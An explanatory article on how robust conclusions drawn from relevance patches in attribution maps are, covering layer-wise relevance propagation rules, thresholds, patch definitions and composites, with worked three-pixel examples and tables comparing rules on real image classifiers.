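# How robust are conclusions from relevance patches? Propagation rules, thresholds and patch definitions in attribution maps

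## From a prediction to a relevance patch

A relevance patch is a region of an image that an analyst treats as one unit of high importance for a neural network's prediction. It comes at the end of a chain of calculations: a classifier produces a prediction, an attribution method spreads that prediction over the pixels as scores, and the analyst keeps the high scores and groups them into regions. People read those regions as the places where the model "focuses". A clinician may want to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant tissue, and a developer may want to trace an error to a misleading feature. Both uses, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) describe in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, go wrong if the regions owe more to the calculation than to the model. (The similar term "relevance patching" belongs to language-model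 research, where Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use it for a different technique, a fast estimate of what happens when one swaps a model's internal activations between two prompts.)

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values and returns one number, called a logit, for each class it can recognise, such as "boat" or "horse". The class with the largest logit is the prediction. Many networks end with a softmax, which converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

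None of these numbers shows which part of the image produced it. An attribution map, or heatmap, is an array that gives each input element, usually each pixel, a score for its contribution to a chosen output. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, write the score of pixel $p$ as $h_p = \mathcal{H}(x, f, p)$, where $x$ is the image and $f$ is the classifier's score for a class. The analyst chooses the function $\mathcal{H}$, and the choice determines what the scores mean. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish two kinds of map. Maps built from gradients measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, so they show what would make this image more or less of a car. Maps that split the score itself into parts show what makes it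 a car in the first place.

### Sharing out the score

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a class's score among the pixels of the image. Each neuron in a neural network combines weighted signals from neurons in the layer below. LRP works backwards through these layers. It starts with the score of the chosen class, gives each neuron in the layer below a share that depends on how much that neuron contributed, and repeats the step until it reaches the pixels. A neuron that fed several neurons above it receives a share from each, and LRP adds these shares together. A pixel's relevance is the total it receives. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

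The guiding property is conservation: total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next. Montavon and colleagues compare it to an electrical circuit, where the current that enters at one end must come out at the others. In symbols,

$$\sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_k R_k = f(x),$$

where $R_i$ is the relevance of input element $i$, and $j$ and $k$ run over the neurons of two successive layers. If the logit for "boat" is 12 and conservation holds exactly, the scores in the map add up to 12.

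Conservation is a rather weak guarantee. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy with different results. Their counterexample is a linear classifier, whose score is a sum of contributions from its inputs. Suppose two inputs contribute +3 and −1, so the score is 2. One formula ignores the signs and divides the 2 in proportion to the size of each contribution, which gives 1.5 and 0.5. Another leaves the contributions unchanged, as +3 and −1. Both maps sum to 2, but the second input counts as evidence for the class in the first map and against it in the second. Bach and colleagues consider the formula that ignores signs unrealistic for many problems, but conservation alone does not rule it out. Checking that the scores add up to the logit can therefore catch some errors in the code, but it cannot confirm that the relevance was assigned to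 the right inputs.

### The choices along the way

Between the prediction and a published conclusion the analyst makes at least nine choices, in roughly this order.

1. The output to explain is the number that LRP shares out, for instance the logit of the predicted class, the logit of another class or the difference between two logits.
2. The form of the network determines which layers the rules act on, since an analyst may first rewrite the network into an equivalent one (canonization), for example by merging batch normalization, a rescaling step, into the adjacent layer.
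3. The propagation rule for each layer is the formula that divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs, and a full assignment of rules to layers is a composite.
4. Pooling over colour channels turns the separate red, green and blue scores of a pixel into one score.
5. The treatment of negative scores settles whether evidence against the class stays in the map, drops to zero or counts as importance through its absolute value.
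6. Normalization rescales the map so that one cut-off or one colour scale can serve for many images.
7. The threshold is the cut-off above which a pixel counts as relevant, and applying it leaves a yes-or-no map, the mask.
8. The patch definition fixes what counts as one region, such as a connected part of the mask or a highly ranked grid cell.
9. The summary statistic condenses the patches into a number, such as the share of the image they cover.

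One full set of these choices is a configuration. Software defaults set some of the choices, which makes them easy to overlook. Zennit, an LRP package that Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021) present in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, comes with a composite that applies one rule to fully connected layers, another to convolutional layers and a third to the first convolutional layer. A user who calls it chooses all three rules in one line of code. Anders and colleagues recommend this composite as best practice, which is a reason to use it. But using it is still a choice, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) asks analysts to justify the rule for each layer.

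A relevance map depends on which output it explains, a choice that usually gets too little attention. LRP commonly starts from a logit. For example, the gait-recognition study *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* removes the softmax before applying LRP. Each class has its own map because LRP redistributes the score of each target class separately, as *What is relevant in a text document?* explains. "The region the model looks at" is therefore shorthand for the region that holds the relevance for one class. Starting from the difference between two logits gives another map, which highlights what separates the two classes.

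Even pooling the colour channels can create or erase a patch. Suppose the three channels of a pixel have relevance +2, −1 and −1. Their sum is 0, so the pixel drops out of the mask, but their Euclidean norm is about 2.4, which may make the pixel one of the brightest in the image. Samek and colleagues sum the channels for LRP, which keeps the signs, and use norms for the gradient maps they compare it with.

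Papers also differ in how they treat negative scores. The heatmaps of tissue slides in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* run from −1 to 1, with blue for pixels that contradict the class and red for pixels that support it. Grobrügge, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability in AI-Based Applications*, set all negative values to zero, then average, normalize and apply a threshold that adapts to the map. For gradient-based methods, they also merge scattered specks into larger areas. They compare the overlap of masks from six attribution methods and find surprisingly little agreement except between methods with similar algorithms. The processing must account for some of that overlap, or lack of it, since the merging step applies only to gradient-based methods.

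### Four conclusions from the same patch

The most common reading of a relevance patch is that *the model uses this region*, so changing the region should change the output. High relevance suggests this but does not establish it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that satisfy two axioms, including the widely used Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Completeness requires the scores to sum to the difference between the output and its average over a set of reference inputs. Linearity requires that, in a model that only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature receives the score it would get alone. The paper proves that for any score and any behaviour near the image, a moderately rich model class contains a model that has both, because the score also depends on the model's behaviour far away, at the reference inputs.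 A test based only on the scores is therefore not guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the model responds near the image. In particular, a positive score does not imply that raising the feature raises the output.

The theorem does not automatically apply to LRP, since conservation is a looser condition than completeness and LRP need not satisfy linearity. But in the image experiments, every method that Bilodeau and colleagues tested, including plain gradients, did about as well as guessing. Those experiments scored individual pixels, so they provide less evidence about large patches. Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly with changed inputs instead, which also works for patches.

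A model can also use a region that carries no information about the class. For instance, it may subtract the brightness of a strip of background to correct for lighting. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that various popular methods give suppressors non-zero importance. A patch on the background may correctly show what the model uses but give a doctor no information about the disease.

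*The model does not use that region.* The evidence for this claim is the absence of a relevance patch, which has many possible causes. The region may fall just below the threshold. Its relevance may be negative and removed when the analyst sets negative values to zero. Positive and negative channel scores may cancel. Bilodeau and colleagues also show, for the methods their theorem covers, that a zero score does not imply an insensitive model. They cite a clinical-trial analysis that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect. A negative claim needs support from a test of the low-scoring region itself. One version of faithfulness in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), "no false positives", measures how well an explanation identifies truly insignificant features as insignificant, not whether the features it scores low are insignificant. A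 map that gave every region a low score would therefore pass.

Claiming that model A focuses more narrowly than model B requires using the same configuration for both models and showing that the ranking survives a change of configuration. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports that a new training method cut the attribution area of ViT-B/16, a standard image model, from 55.01% to 31.04%. But the choice of attribution method can change such figures greatly even when the model stays the same. In *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023), the share of pixels scoring at most 5% of the map's maximum was 48% with relevance propagation and 88% with three other methods. This measure differs from attribution area, so the figures cannot be compared directly. The 2026 paper has a more relevant result. After the new training, the share of the map's total score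 that falls on the object increased with two attribution methods, but by very different amounts, from 0.55 to 0.68 with one and from 0.740 to 0.750 with the other.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) scored six vision models by how well people's clicks matched the models' attribution maps, then repeated the analysis with a second attribution method, the kind of check such comparisons need. Scores fell (from 0.860 to 0.738 for one model), but the order of the models stayed broadly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.714. With only six models, a correlation of that size is compatible with chance (p = 0.111).

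*The model relies on a shortcut.* A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. This conclusion needs the most support. A domain expert has to judge that the feature is irrelevant, and someone has to show that it drives predictions on images other than the one being examined. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measure this effect with a "spurious score" in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They add the tag to images that the model does not assign to the suspect class and count how often the prediction switches to that class. The score requires no attribution map. They also tested maps from four gradient-based methods. The maps could reveal a visible tag that the analyst already suspected, but they did poorly when the shortcut was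 a blurred background, and they sometimes pointed to a shortcut in models that did not rely on one.

LRP maps can expose a shortcut that is visible, compact and easy to recognise as irrelevant to the task. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a face classifier learned to exploit a watermark, which has all three properties, and the heatmaps show this clearly.

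### Stability and faithfulness

People who call a map "robust" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A map is stable under analysis choices if the conclusion drawn from it survives a different rule, threshold or method. *SAM* (2020) found that maps from one perturbation-based method changed markedly with a blur setting and with the number of optimization steps. A change of method can even reverse a conclusion. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) used both LRP and SmoothGrad to explain a model that estimates age from brain scans. LRP indicated that the model relied more on the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities of the brain, in patients with multiple sclerosis than in healthy people. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, indicated that the model relied on them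 less in patients, so at least one of the two results must be wrong.

A map can also be stable under small changes to the input. The usual measure is max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map when the input moves within a small radius. Much of the literature calls this stability the robustness of an attribution, although *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) objects that the usual tests mix up the stability of the map with the stability of the model. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) observes that a method can get the best possible sensitivity score without being accurate, by returning the same map for every image. The same paper shows that moderate smoothing can both lower sensitivity and improve accuracy.

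Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the model's output depends on. Plausibility is whether the map looks right to a person, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes the complaint that researchers often conflate the two. Faithfulness has several measures, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common ones can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity measures the difference between the change in output that a map predicts and the actual change. Sufficiency measures how much of the score is lost when only the marked region is kept, so a small loss is good. Comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when the marked region is removed, so a large loss is good.

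Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favour different maps, as an invented example shows. A photograph shows two boats on water, and the model gives "boat" a probability of 0.9. The probability stays at 0.9 if one boat is removed, falls to 0.7 if the water is removed, whether one or both boats remain, and falls to 0.1 if only the water remains. One map marks the left boat and another marks the water. Keeping only the left boat lowers the probability by 0.2 and keeping only the water lowers it by 0.8, so sufficiency favours the boat map. Deleting the left boat leaves the probability unchanged, because the other boat remains, while deleting the water lowers it by 0.2, so comprehensiveness favours the water map. Anyone who claims that a patch is faithful therefore has to say which criterion they are using.

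Agreement between configurations does not show that a relevance patch marks the signal, either. Siegel and colleagues also trained models on tasks where they knew which brain structure carried the signal. LRP highlighted large areas outside that structure under several sets of rules.

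## How propagation rules divide relevance

Conservation fixes the total relevance a neuron passes to its inputs, and the propagation rule determines how much each input receives. Every rule uses the contributions a neuron received when the network made its prediction. Input $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, where $x_i$ is the input's value and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection. The neuron adds these contributions and a constant bias $b_j$ to get a total $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$. In most image classifiers, a ReLU then passes on positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

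Positive and negative contributions to a neuron often nearly cancel, and the rules differ mainly in how much they count the cancelled evidence. A network with three pixels and no biases illustrates this. Pixel 1 contributes +5 to hidden neuron $h_1$ and pixel 2 contributes −4, so $h_1 = 1$. Pixel 3 contributes +2 to hidden neuron $h_2$, so $h_2 = 2$. The output is $h_1 + h_2 = 3$. Nothing cancels at the output, where LRP-0, the simplest rule, gives $h_1$ a relevance of 1 and $h_2$ a relevance of 2. The examples below keep that step fixed and change only the rule between the hidden neurons and the pixels.

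### LRP-0 and epsilon

LRP-0 divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

Pixel 1 receives $5/1$ of the relevance of $h_1$ and pixel 2 receives $-4/1$ of it, so the map is (5, −4, 2). The scores sum to the output, 3, as conservation requires. Pixel 1's score is larger than the output because the rule counts its contribution in full, even though pixel 2 cancels most of it.

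In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives the same map as gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's value by the slope of the output with respect to that pixel. If we write the relevance of an active neuron as its total times some factor, $R_j = z_j c_j$, the total cancels against the denominator of the rule, which leaves $R_i = x_i \sum_j w_{ij} c_j$. The factor for input $i$ is therefore $\sum_j w_{ij} c_j$, summed over the active neurons, the same sum the chain rule uses to compute gradients.

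This result is often stated for networks without biases, but it also holds with biases if the bias stays in the denominator, as in the LRP-0 formula that Koenen and Wright (2023) give in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*. The bias then receives a share of the relevance. Suppose $h_1$ has a bias of 1, so that $h_1 = 2$ and the output is 4. The map is still (5, −4, 2), which sums to 3, and the remaining 1 goes to the bias. If the bias is dropped from the denominator, the map becomes (10, −8, 2), which sums to 4 but no longer equals gradient times input. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* describes a setting that drops the bias in this way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats LRP as conserving relevance by construction, which is too strong for networks with biases. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and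 Recurrent Neural Networks*, write conservation with an approximate equals sign for this reason.

The link to gradients also explains why LRP-0 maps are noisy in deep networks, where gradients themselves become noisy, a problem known as gradient shattering. The example shows this on a small scale. If the contribution of pixel 2 moves from −4.99 to −5.01, the neuron $h_1$ goes from 0.01 to zero. The output barely changes, but the score of pixel 1 drops from 5 to 0.

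The epsilon rule adds a constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the total:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

A tiny epsilon, such as Zennit's default of $10^{-6}$, only prevents division by zero. A large epsilon absorbs some of the relevance. A neuron with a positive total $z_j$ and no bias passes on only the fraction $z_j/(z_j+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $h_1$ passes on half of its relevance and $h_2$ two thirds, so the map is (2.5, −2, 1.33) and sums to 1.83 instead of 3. Neurons with small totals lose the largest fraction, whether because their inputs are weak or because strong inputs cancel out, and this makes the map sparser. The jump in the score of pixel 1 also shrinks, from 5 to about 0.05.

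A large epsilon therefore stabilizes the arithmetic but also removes evidence from the map, which leaves a gap between the sum of the scores and the logit that is not caused by a bug. It does not change the ranking in the example, since $5/(1+\varepsilon)$ exceeds $4/(2+\varepsilon)$ for every positive epsilon.

### Gamma

The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive connections:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+) + b_j + \gamma b_j^+}\, R_j,$$

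where $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the example, gamma multiplies the contribution of pixel 1 by $1+\gamma$ and leaves that of pixel 2 alone. Their scores are

$$R_1 = \frac{5(1+\gamma)}{1+5\gamma}, \qquad R_2 = \frac{-4}{1+5\gamma}, \qquad R_3 = 2.$$

At $\gamma = 0$ this is LRP-0. As $\gamma$ grows, $R_1$ falls towards 1 and $R_2$ rises towards 0, and the map approaches (1, 0, 2), which is the result of counting only positive contributions. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) state the same limit for the general formula in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*.

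The highest-scoring pixel changes from pixel 1 to pixel 3 when $\gamma$ rises above 0.6, the value at which $R_1$ equals pixel 3's score of 2 (from $5 + 5\gamma = 2 + 10\gamma$). Zennit's default of 0.25 gives scores of (2.78, −1.78, 2), while a gamma of 1 gives (1.67, −0.67, 2). An analyst using the default and another using 1 would both report that they used "the gamma rule", but they would name different pixels as the most important.

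*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) gives robustness as the reason for favouring positive contributions. In the example, the default gamma has already reduced pixel 1's score to about 0.05 when $h_1$ is about to switch off, so the map no longer jumps.

The formula assumes that inputs are never negative, because it boosts positive weights, and a positive weight on a negative input lowers the neuron's activation. Hidden layers after a ReLU satisfy this assumption, but normalized pixels often do not. Zennit implements a generalized version that handles negative inputs symmetrically and agrees with the original on positive inputs.

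### Alpha-beta and the positive-only rule

The alpha-beta rule separates the positive from the negative contributions and divides a fixed amount of relevance within each group:

$$R_i = \sum_j R_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{P_j} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{N_j} \right), \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\ \beta \ge 0.$$

Here $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the positive and negative parts of a contribution. $P_j$ and $N_j$ are the sums of the positive and negative parts at neuron $j$, including the bias in whichever matches its sign. Inputs that excited the neuron share $\alpha R_j$, and inputs that inhibited it share $-\beta R_j$, which Montavon and colleagues call "counter-relevance". Some papers put a plus sign between the two terms and require $\alpha + \beta = 1$. This makes $\beta$ negative, so anyone copying parameters from a paper into a software package needs to check the sign of $\beta$.

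With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only the positive term remains. This positive-only rule, also known as the z⁺-rule, gives (1, 0, 2). Pixel 2 gets zero relevance, although removing it would raise the output from 3 to 7. The rule is attractive partly because it has no parameter to tune, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out.

The other common setting is $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. At $h_1$, pixel 1 is the only positive input and receives $2 \times 1 = 2$, while pixel 2 is the only negative input and receives $-1 \times 1 = -1$. At $h_2$, pixel 3 receives $2 \times 2 = 4$, but there is no negative input to receive the offsetting −2. The map is therefore (2, −1, 4), which sums to 5 although the output is 3.

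Binder and colleagues show that the shares add up to $1 + \beta - \beta = 1$, but their argument holds only if there is at least one contribution of each sign. Without a negative contribution, the second fraction is 0/0. Setting it to zero, a common convention, leaves the sum at 5. Zennit's small stabilizer in the denominator has the same effect. Software could instead switch to $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ for neurons without negative inputs. The map would then be (2, −1, 2), which sums to 3, and pixel 3 would tie with pixel 1 instead of clearly leading. The problem also gets worse with depth. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ at the output layer as well, the map is (4, −2, 8) and sums to 10.

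*Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) found the rule with a non-zero beta "quite unstable" when inputs or weights contained zeros, and switched to what it calls the epsilon-stabilized rule. But the formula it prints contains only positive contributions, with an epsilon of $10^{-16}$, so it is actually the positive-only rule. A methods section that gives only the name of a rule may therefore not be enough to reproduce the map.

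Alpha-beta also differs from LRP-0 and gamma in that the amounts it assigns do not depend on how much evidence cancelled. If pixels 1 and 2 contributed +100 and −99 instead of +5 and −4, LRP-0 would give them 100 and −99, but the setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ would still give 2 and −1, and the positive-only rule would still give 1 and 0.

### Rules for pixels: box and flat

Pixels need different treatment from hidden neurons because they can be negative after normalization and because zero has no special meaning for them. A black pixel has the value 0 in raw image data, so LRP-0 always gives it zero relevance, even if its darkness is what the network responded to. The box rule (zᴮ-rule) uses the known range of pixel values instead:

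$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_k q_{kj}}\, R_j, \qquad q_{ij} = \begin{cases} w_{ij}\,(x_i - l_i) & \text{if } w_{ij} \ge 0, \\ |w_{ij}|\,(h_i - x_i) & \text{if } w_{ij} < 0, \end{cases}$$

where $l_i$ and $h_i$ are the lowest and highest values that pixel $i$ can take, and $k$ runs over all the inputs of neuron $j$. For a positive weight the numerator is the weight times the pixel's distance from its lowest value. For a negative weight it is the size of the weight times the distance from the highest value. Each pixel therefore gets credit for how far it is from the value that would suit the neuron least.

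Suppose all three pixels have the value 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights 10, −8 and 4. The contributions are 5, −4 and 2, as before. The numerators at $h_1$ are $10 \times 0.5 = 5$ and $8 \times 0.5 = 4$, so the map is (0.56, 0.44, 2). Pixel 2 now has positive relevance because a brighter pixel 2 would have suppressed $h_1$ even more. The map also depends on the bounds. On a scale from −1 to 1, the same values would give (0.79, 0.21, 2). According to Zennit's documentation, users who normalize their images must adapt the bounds, usually for each colour channel. For inputs without bounds, the w²-rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

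The flat rule ignores both weights and pixel values. It divides a neuron's relevance equally among the $n_j$ inputs connected to it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{1}{n_j}\, R_j.$$

If $h_1$ is connected only to pixels 1 and 2, the map is (0.5, 0.5, 2). The flat rule gives a share even to an input with a weight of zero. This is an extreme case of a point that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes about LRP, that some rules give relevance to inputs that have no effect on the output. The flat rule is still useful for showing which area of the image feeds a neuron (its receptive field), though it does not identify the important pixels inside that area. This matters for studying relevance patches because the bright regions become larger and smoother as more layers use the flat rule, whatever the network responded to inside them.

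These are the maps for the three-pixel network, with LRP-0 at the output in every row:

| Rule between pixels and hidden neurons | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 5 | −4 | 2 | 3 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.5 | −2 | 1.33 | 1.83 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 2.78 | −1.78 | 2 | 3 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.67 | −0.67 | 2 | 3 |
| Alpha 1, beta 0 (positive-only) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 2 | −1 | 4 | 5 |
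| Box, pixel value 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 2 | 3 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |

### Composites

Early applications of LRP used one rule for the whole network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the drawbacks by applying LRP to the image classifier VGG-16 on a photograph of a dog and a cat. LRP-0 in every layer produces a noisy map. Using alpha-beta throughout gives a clean map, but it highlights much the same areas for "Tiger Cat" as for "Bernese Mountain Dog".

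A composite is meant to avoid both problems by assigning rules by layer position. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a pattern in which the fully connected layers near the output use LRP-0 or a small epsilon, the convolutional layers below them use alpha-beta, and the input layer uses the flat or the box rule.

Near the output, LRP has only a simple part of the network to explain, so LRP-0 has accumulated little noise. Negative contributions are also worth keeping there, because evidence against one class often separates it from another. Alpha-beta has a further problem at the output, where logits can be negative. If a logit of −3 is made up of contributions +2 and −5, LRP-0 correctly returns +2 and −5. The positive-only rule assigns the whole −3 to the input that supported the class, so supporting evidence appears as evidence against. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that this can reverse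 the sign of every score closer to the input.

The many stacked convolutional layers in the middle of the network make it hard to tell whether a single pixel helped or hurt the prediction. Samek and colleagues argue that assigning relevance to a group of pixels is more practical, and that favouring positive contributions, as the gamma and alpha-beta rules do, has this effect. Both rules assume non-negative values, which may not hold at the input, so the box rule or another special rule replaces them there.

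Applying the flat rule near the input also controls the map's resolution. Kohlbrenner and colleagues compare a composite without the rule, one that uses it in the three lowest convolutional layers, and one that uses it in all convolutional and pooling layers. As more layers use the rule, the maps change from showing local details, such as fur patterns, to showing a coarse blob over the animal.

No single composite is standard. Zennit's EpsilonGammaBox composite uses epsilon for fully connected layers, gamma for convolutional layers and box for the first layer. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, which documents another software package, assigns LRP-0 to the upper layers, epsilon to the middle layers and gamma or alpha-beta to the lower layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses gamma in the upper layers, contrary to the usual advice.

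It also reports that composites are empirically more faithful than any single rule. That may hold for typical image classifiers, but not for every network. Samek and colleagues cite tests in which the positive-only rule beat a composite on a network that answers questions about images. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest first trying the positive-only rule in every hidden layer, mainly because it needs no tuning. The dog and cat photograph shows the risk of relying on that rule alone, at least when an image contains objects from several classes. For text models, the epsilon rule has worked well.

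Samek and colleagues also suggest searching over rules and parameters for the best score when an objective measure of quality is available. That is reasonable, but the winning score is then no longer independent evidence for the map. If the measure is overlap with the object, the search will tend to select maps that fall on the object even when the model relies on the background.

### What the rules measure

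Two rules can produce different maps without either being wrong. Both (5, −4, 2) and (1, 0, 2) are correct results of clearly defined calculations that compare the network with different alternatives.

Deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that underlies many of the rules, expresses these alternatives as different choices of reference input for each neuron. Each input's credit is the change it causes in the neuron when it moves from its reference value to its actual value. For LRP-0, the reference is zero for all inputs, so pixel 1 adds 5 to $h_1$ and pixel 2 subtracts 4. The reference for the positive-only rule keeps pixel 2 at its actual value and lowers pixel 1 only until $h_1$ reaches zero. This reduces pixel 1's contribution from 5 to 4, so pixel 1 gets a credit of 1. Gamma lowers both pixels, but pixel 1 by a larger proportion. Epsilon lowers all inputs by the same proportion, but not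 to zero. The flat rule and the general alpha-beta rule have no such derivation.

*Playing the Network Backward* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, 2026) fills the gap for alpha-beta. It describes the backward pass as a two-player game that starts at the output and moves back, layer by layer, to the pixels. An attribution map records how often play reaches each pixel, with each route weighted. Visits on one player's turn count as positive and those on the opponent's turn as negative. Different rules of play produce different attribution methods.

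In the Stopping Game, players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue at each neuron. Optimal play continues through active neurons and stops at inactive ones. After a player continues, the game picks the next input at random, with probability proportional to the size of its weight, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. With weights of 10 and −8, play moves from $h_1$ to pixel 1 with probability 10/18 and to pixel 2 with probability 8/18. Multiplying these probabilities by 18, and counting the opponent's turn as negative, gives the gradients, 10 and −8. Multiplying the gradients by the pixel value of 0.5 gives the LRP-0 scores of 5 and −4.

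The Routing Game splits each neuron into a positive and a negative stream. Within a stream, the player chooses the route and is rewarded for large contributions, with a bonus for spreading the choice over several inputs. With the standard bonus, the best strategy picks each input in proportion to its share of the stream. This reproduces the alpha-beta rule, with alpha and beta as the weights of the two streams. For $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only the positive stream counts. Play moves from the output to $h_1$ with probability 1/3 and to $h_2$ with probability 2/3, and from $h_1$ it always moves to pixel 1. Multiplying the probability of reaching each pixel by the output of 3 gives (1, 0, 2).

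The two games treat cancellation differently. In the Stopping Game, a large weight keeps its full influence even if another weight offsets its effect. In the Routing Game, the neuron's total fixes the amount of relevance, and each input shares it only with inputs of the same sign. LRP-0 therefore measures how steeply the output responds to each pixel, scaled by the pixel's value. The positive-only rule traces the signal left after cancellation back through the inputs that supported it.

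"Epsilon" can also mean two things. In the Routing Game, it is an option to leave the game, and the formula adds it to the total of each stream separately. The ordinary epsilon rule adds it to the net total. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $h_1$ loses a sixth of its relevance under the positive-only rule, because its positive stream totals 5, and half under the ordinary epsilon rule, because its net total is 1.

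Zimmermann and colleagues say that "the architecture does not by itself determine one game". Their treatment of skip connections, where a network adds the outputs of two branches, is an example. The Routing Game divides relevance equally between the branches by convention. Any other split would alter the map but leave every value in the forward calculation unchanged.

The theorems show that each rule is a coherent calculation, though they are exact only for certain networks, mainly those with ReLUs. They do not show that the calculation answers an analyst's question. Suppose the question is how the output changes when a pixel is set to zero. Zeroing pixel 1 lowers the output by 1, not by 5, because $h_1$ cannot fall below zero. Zeroing pixel 2 raises it by 4, and zeroing pixel 3 lowers it by 2. Counted as decreases in output, the effects are (1, −4, 2). The positive-only rule is right about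 pixel 1 and wrong about pixel 2, and the reverse is true of LRP-0. Disagreement can also come from a mistake, such as wrong bounds in the box rule or a reversed sign at the output.

In the example, relevance scores are more consistent across rules for patches than for single pixels. If pixels 1 and 2 form one patch, their scores add up to 1 under every rule in the table except epsilon, and removing both pixels lowers the output by 1. These rules divide that total differently between the two pixels. The totals match only if the analyst keeps the negative scores. Setting them to zero first gives a patch total of 5 with LRP-0 and 1 with the positive-only rule.

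## How much the rule changes the map on real networks

In the three-pixel network, changing the rule changed which pixel scored highest. Real networks redistribute relevance over dozens of layers, so differences between rules could average out or build up. Experiments on image classifiers and language models suggest that they often build up, and that no rule is best on every network or by every measure.

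### Relevance inside the object

Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured how much of a map's positive relevance falls inside the box that annotators drew around an object. They then divided this share by the fraction of the image that the box covers:

$$\mu_w = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}} \cdot \frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{tot}}$ are the positive relevance in the box and in the whole image, and $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{tot}}$ are the sizes of the box and the image in pixels. A map that spreads relevance evenly over the image scores 1. If an object covers a tenth of the image and holds 30% of the positive relevance, the map scores 3. The score cannot exceed 1.25 when the object covers 80% of the image, so small objects have the most influence on the average.

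A high score is a good sign only if the network relies on the object. To check this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues covered either the object or the rest of the image with the average colour. Covering the object lowered the logit of the correct class more, especially when the object was small. This supports using the score averaged over many images, though the network can still rely on the background in any single image.

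The tests used two older convolutional networks. CaffeNet classified about 10,000 Pascal VOC photographs, which can show objects of several classes, and VGG-16 classified 50,000 ImageNet photographs with one labelled class each. The composites follow the pattern described earlier, and some of them use the flat rule at the input.

| Rules | Pascal VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite with alpha 2, beta 1 and flat | 2.716 | 1.902 |
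| Composite with alpha 1, beta 0 | 2.664 | 1.704 |
| Composite with alpha 1, beta 0 and flat | 2.598 | 1.704 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.128 | 1.347 |
| Positive-only rule in every layer | 1.486 | 1.609 |
| Even spread over the image | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The table omits alpha 2, beta 1 in every layer because the ImageNet results list that label twice, with scores of 1.797 and 1.702.

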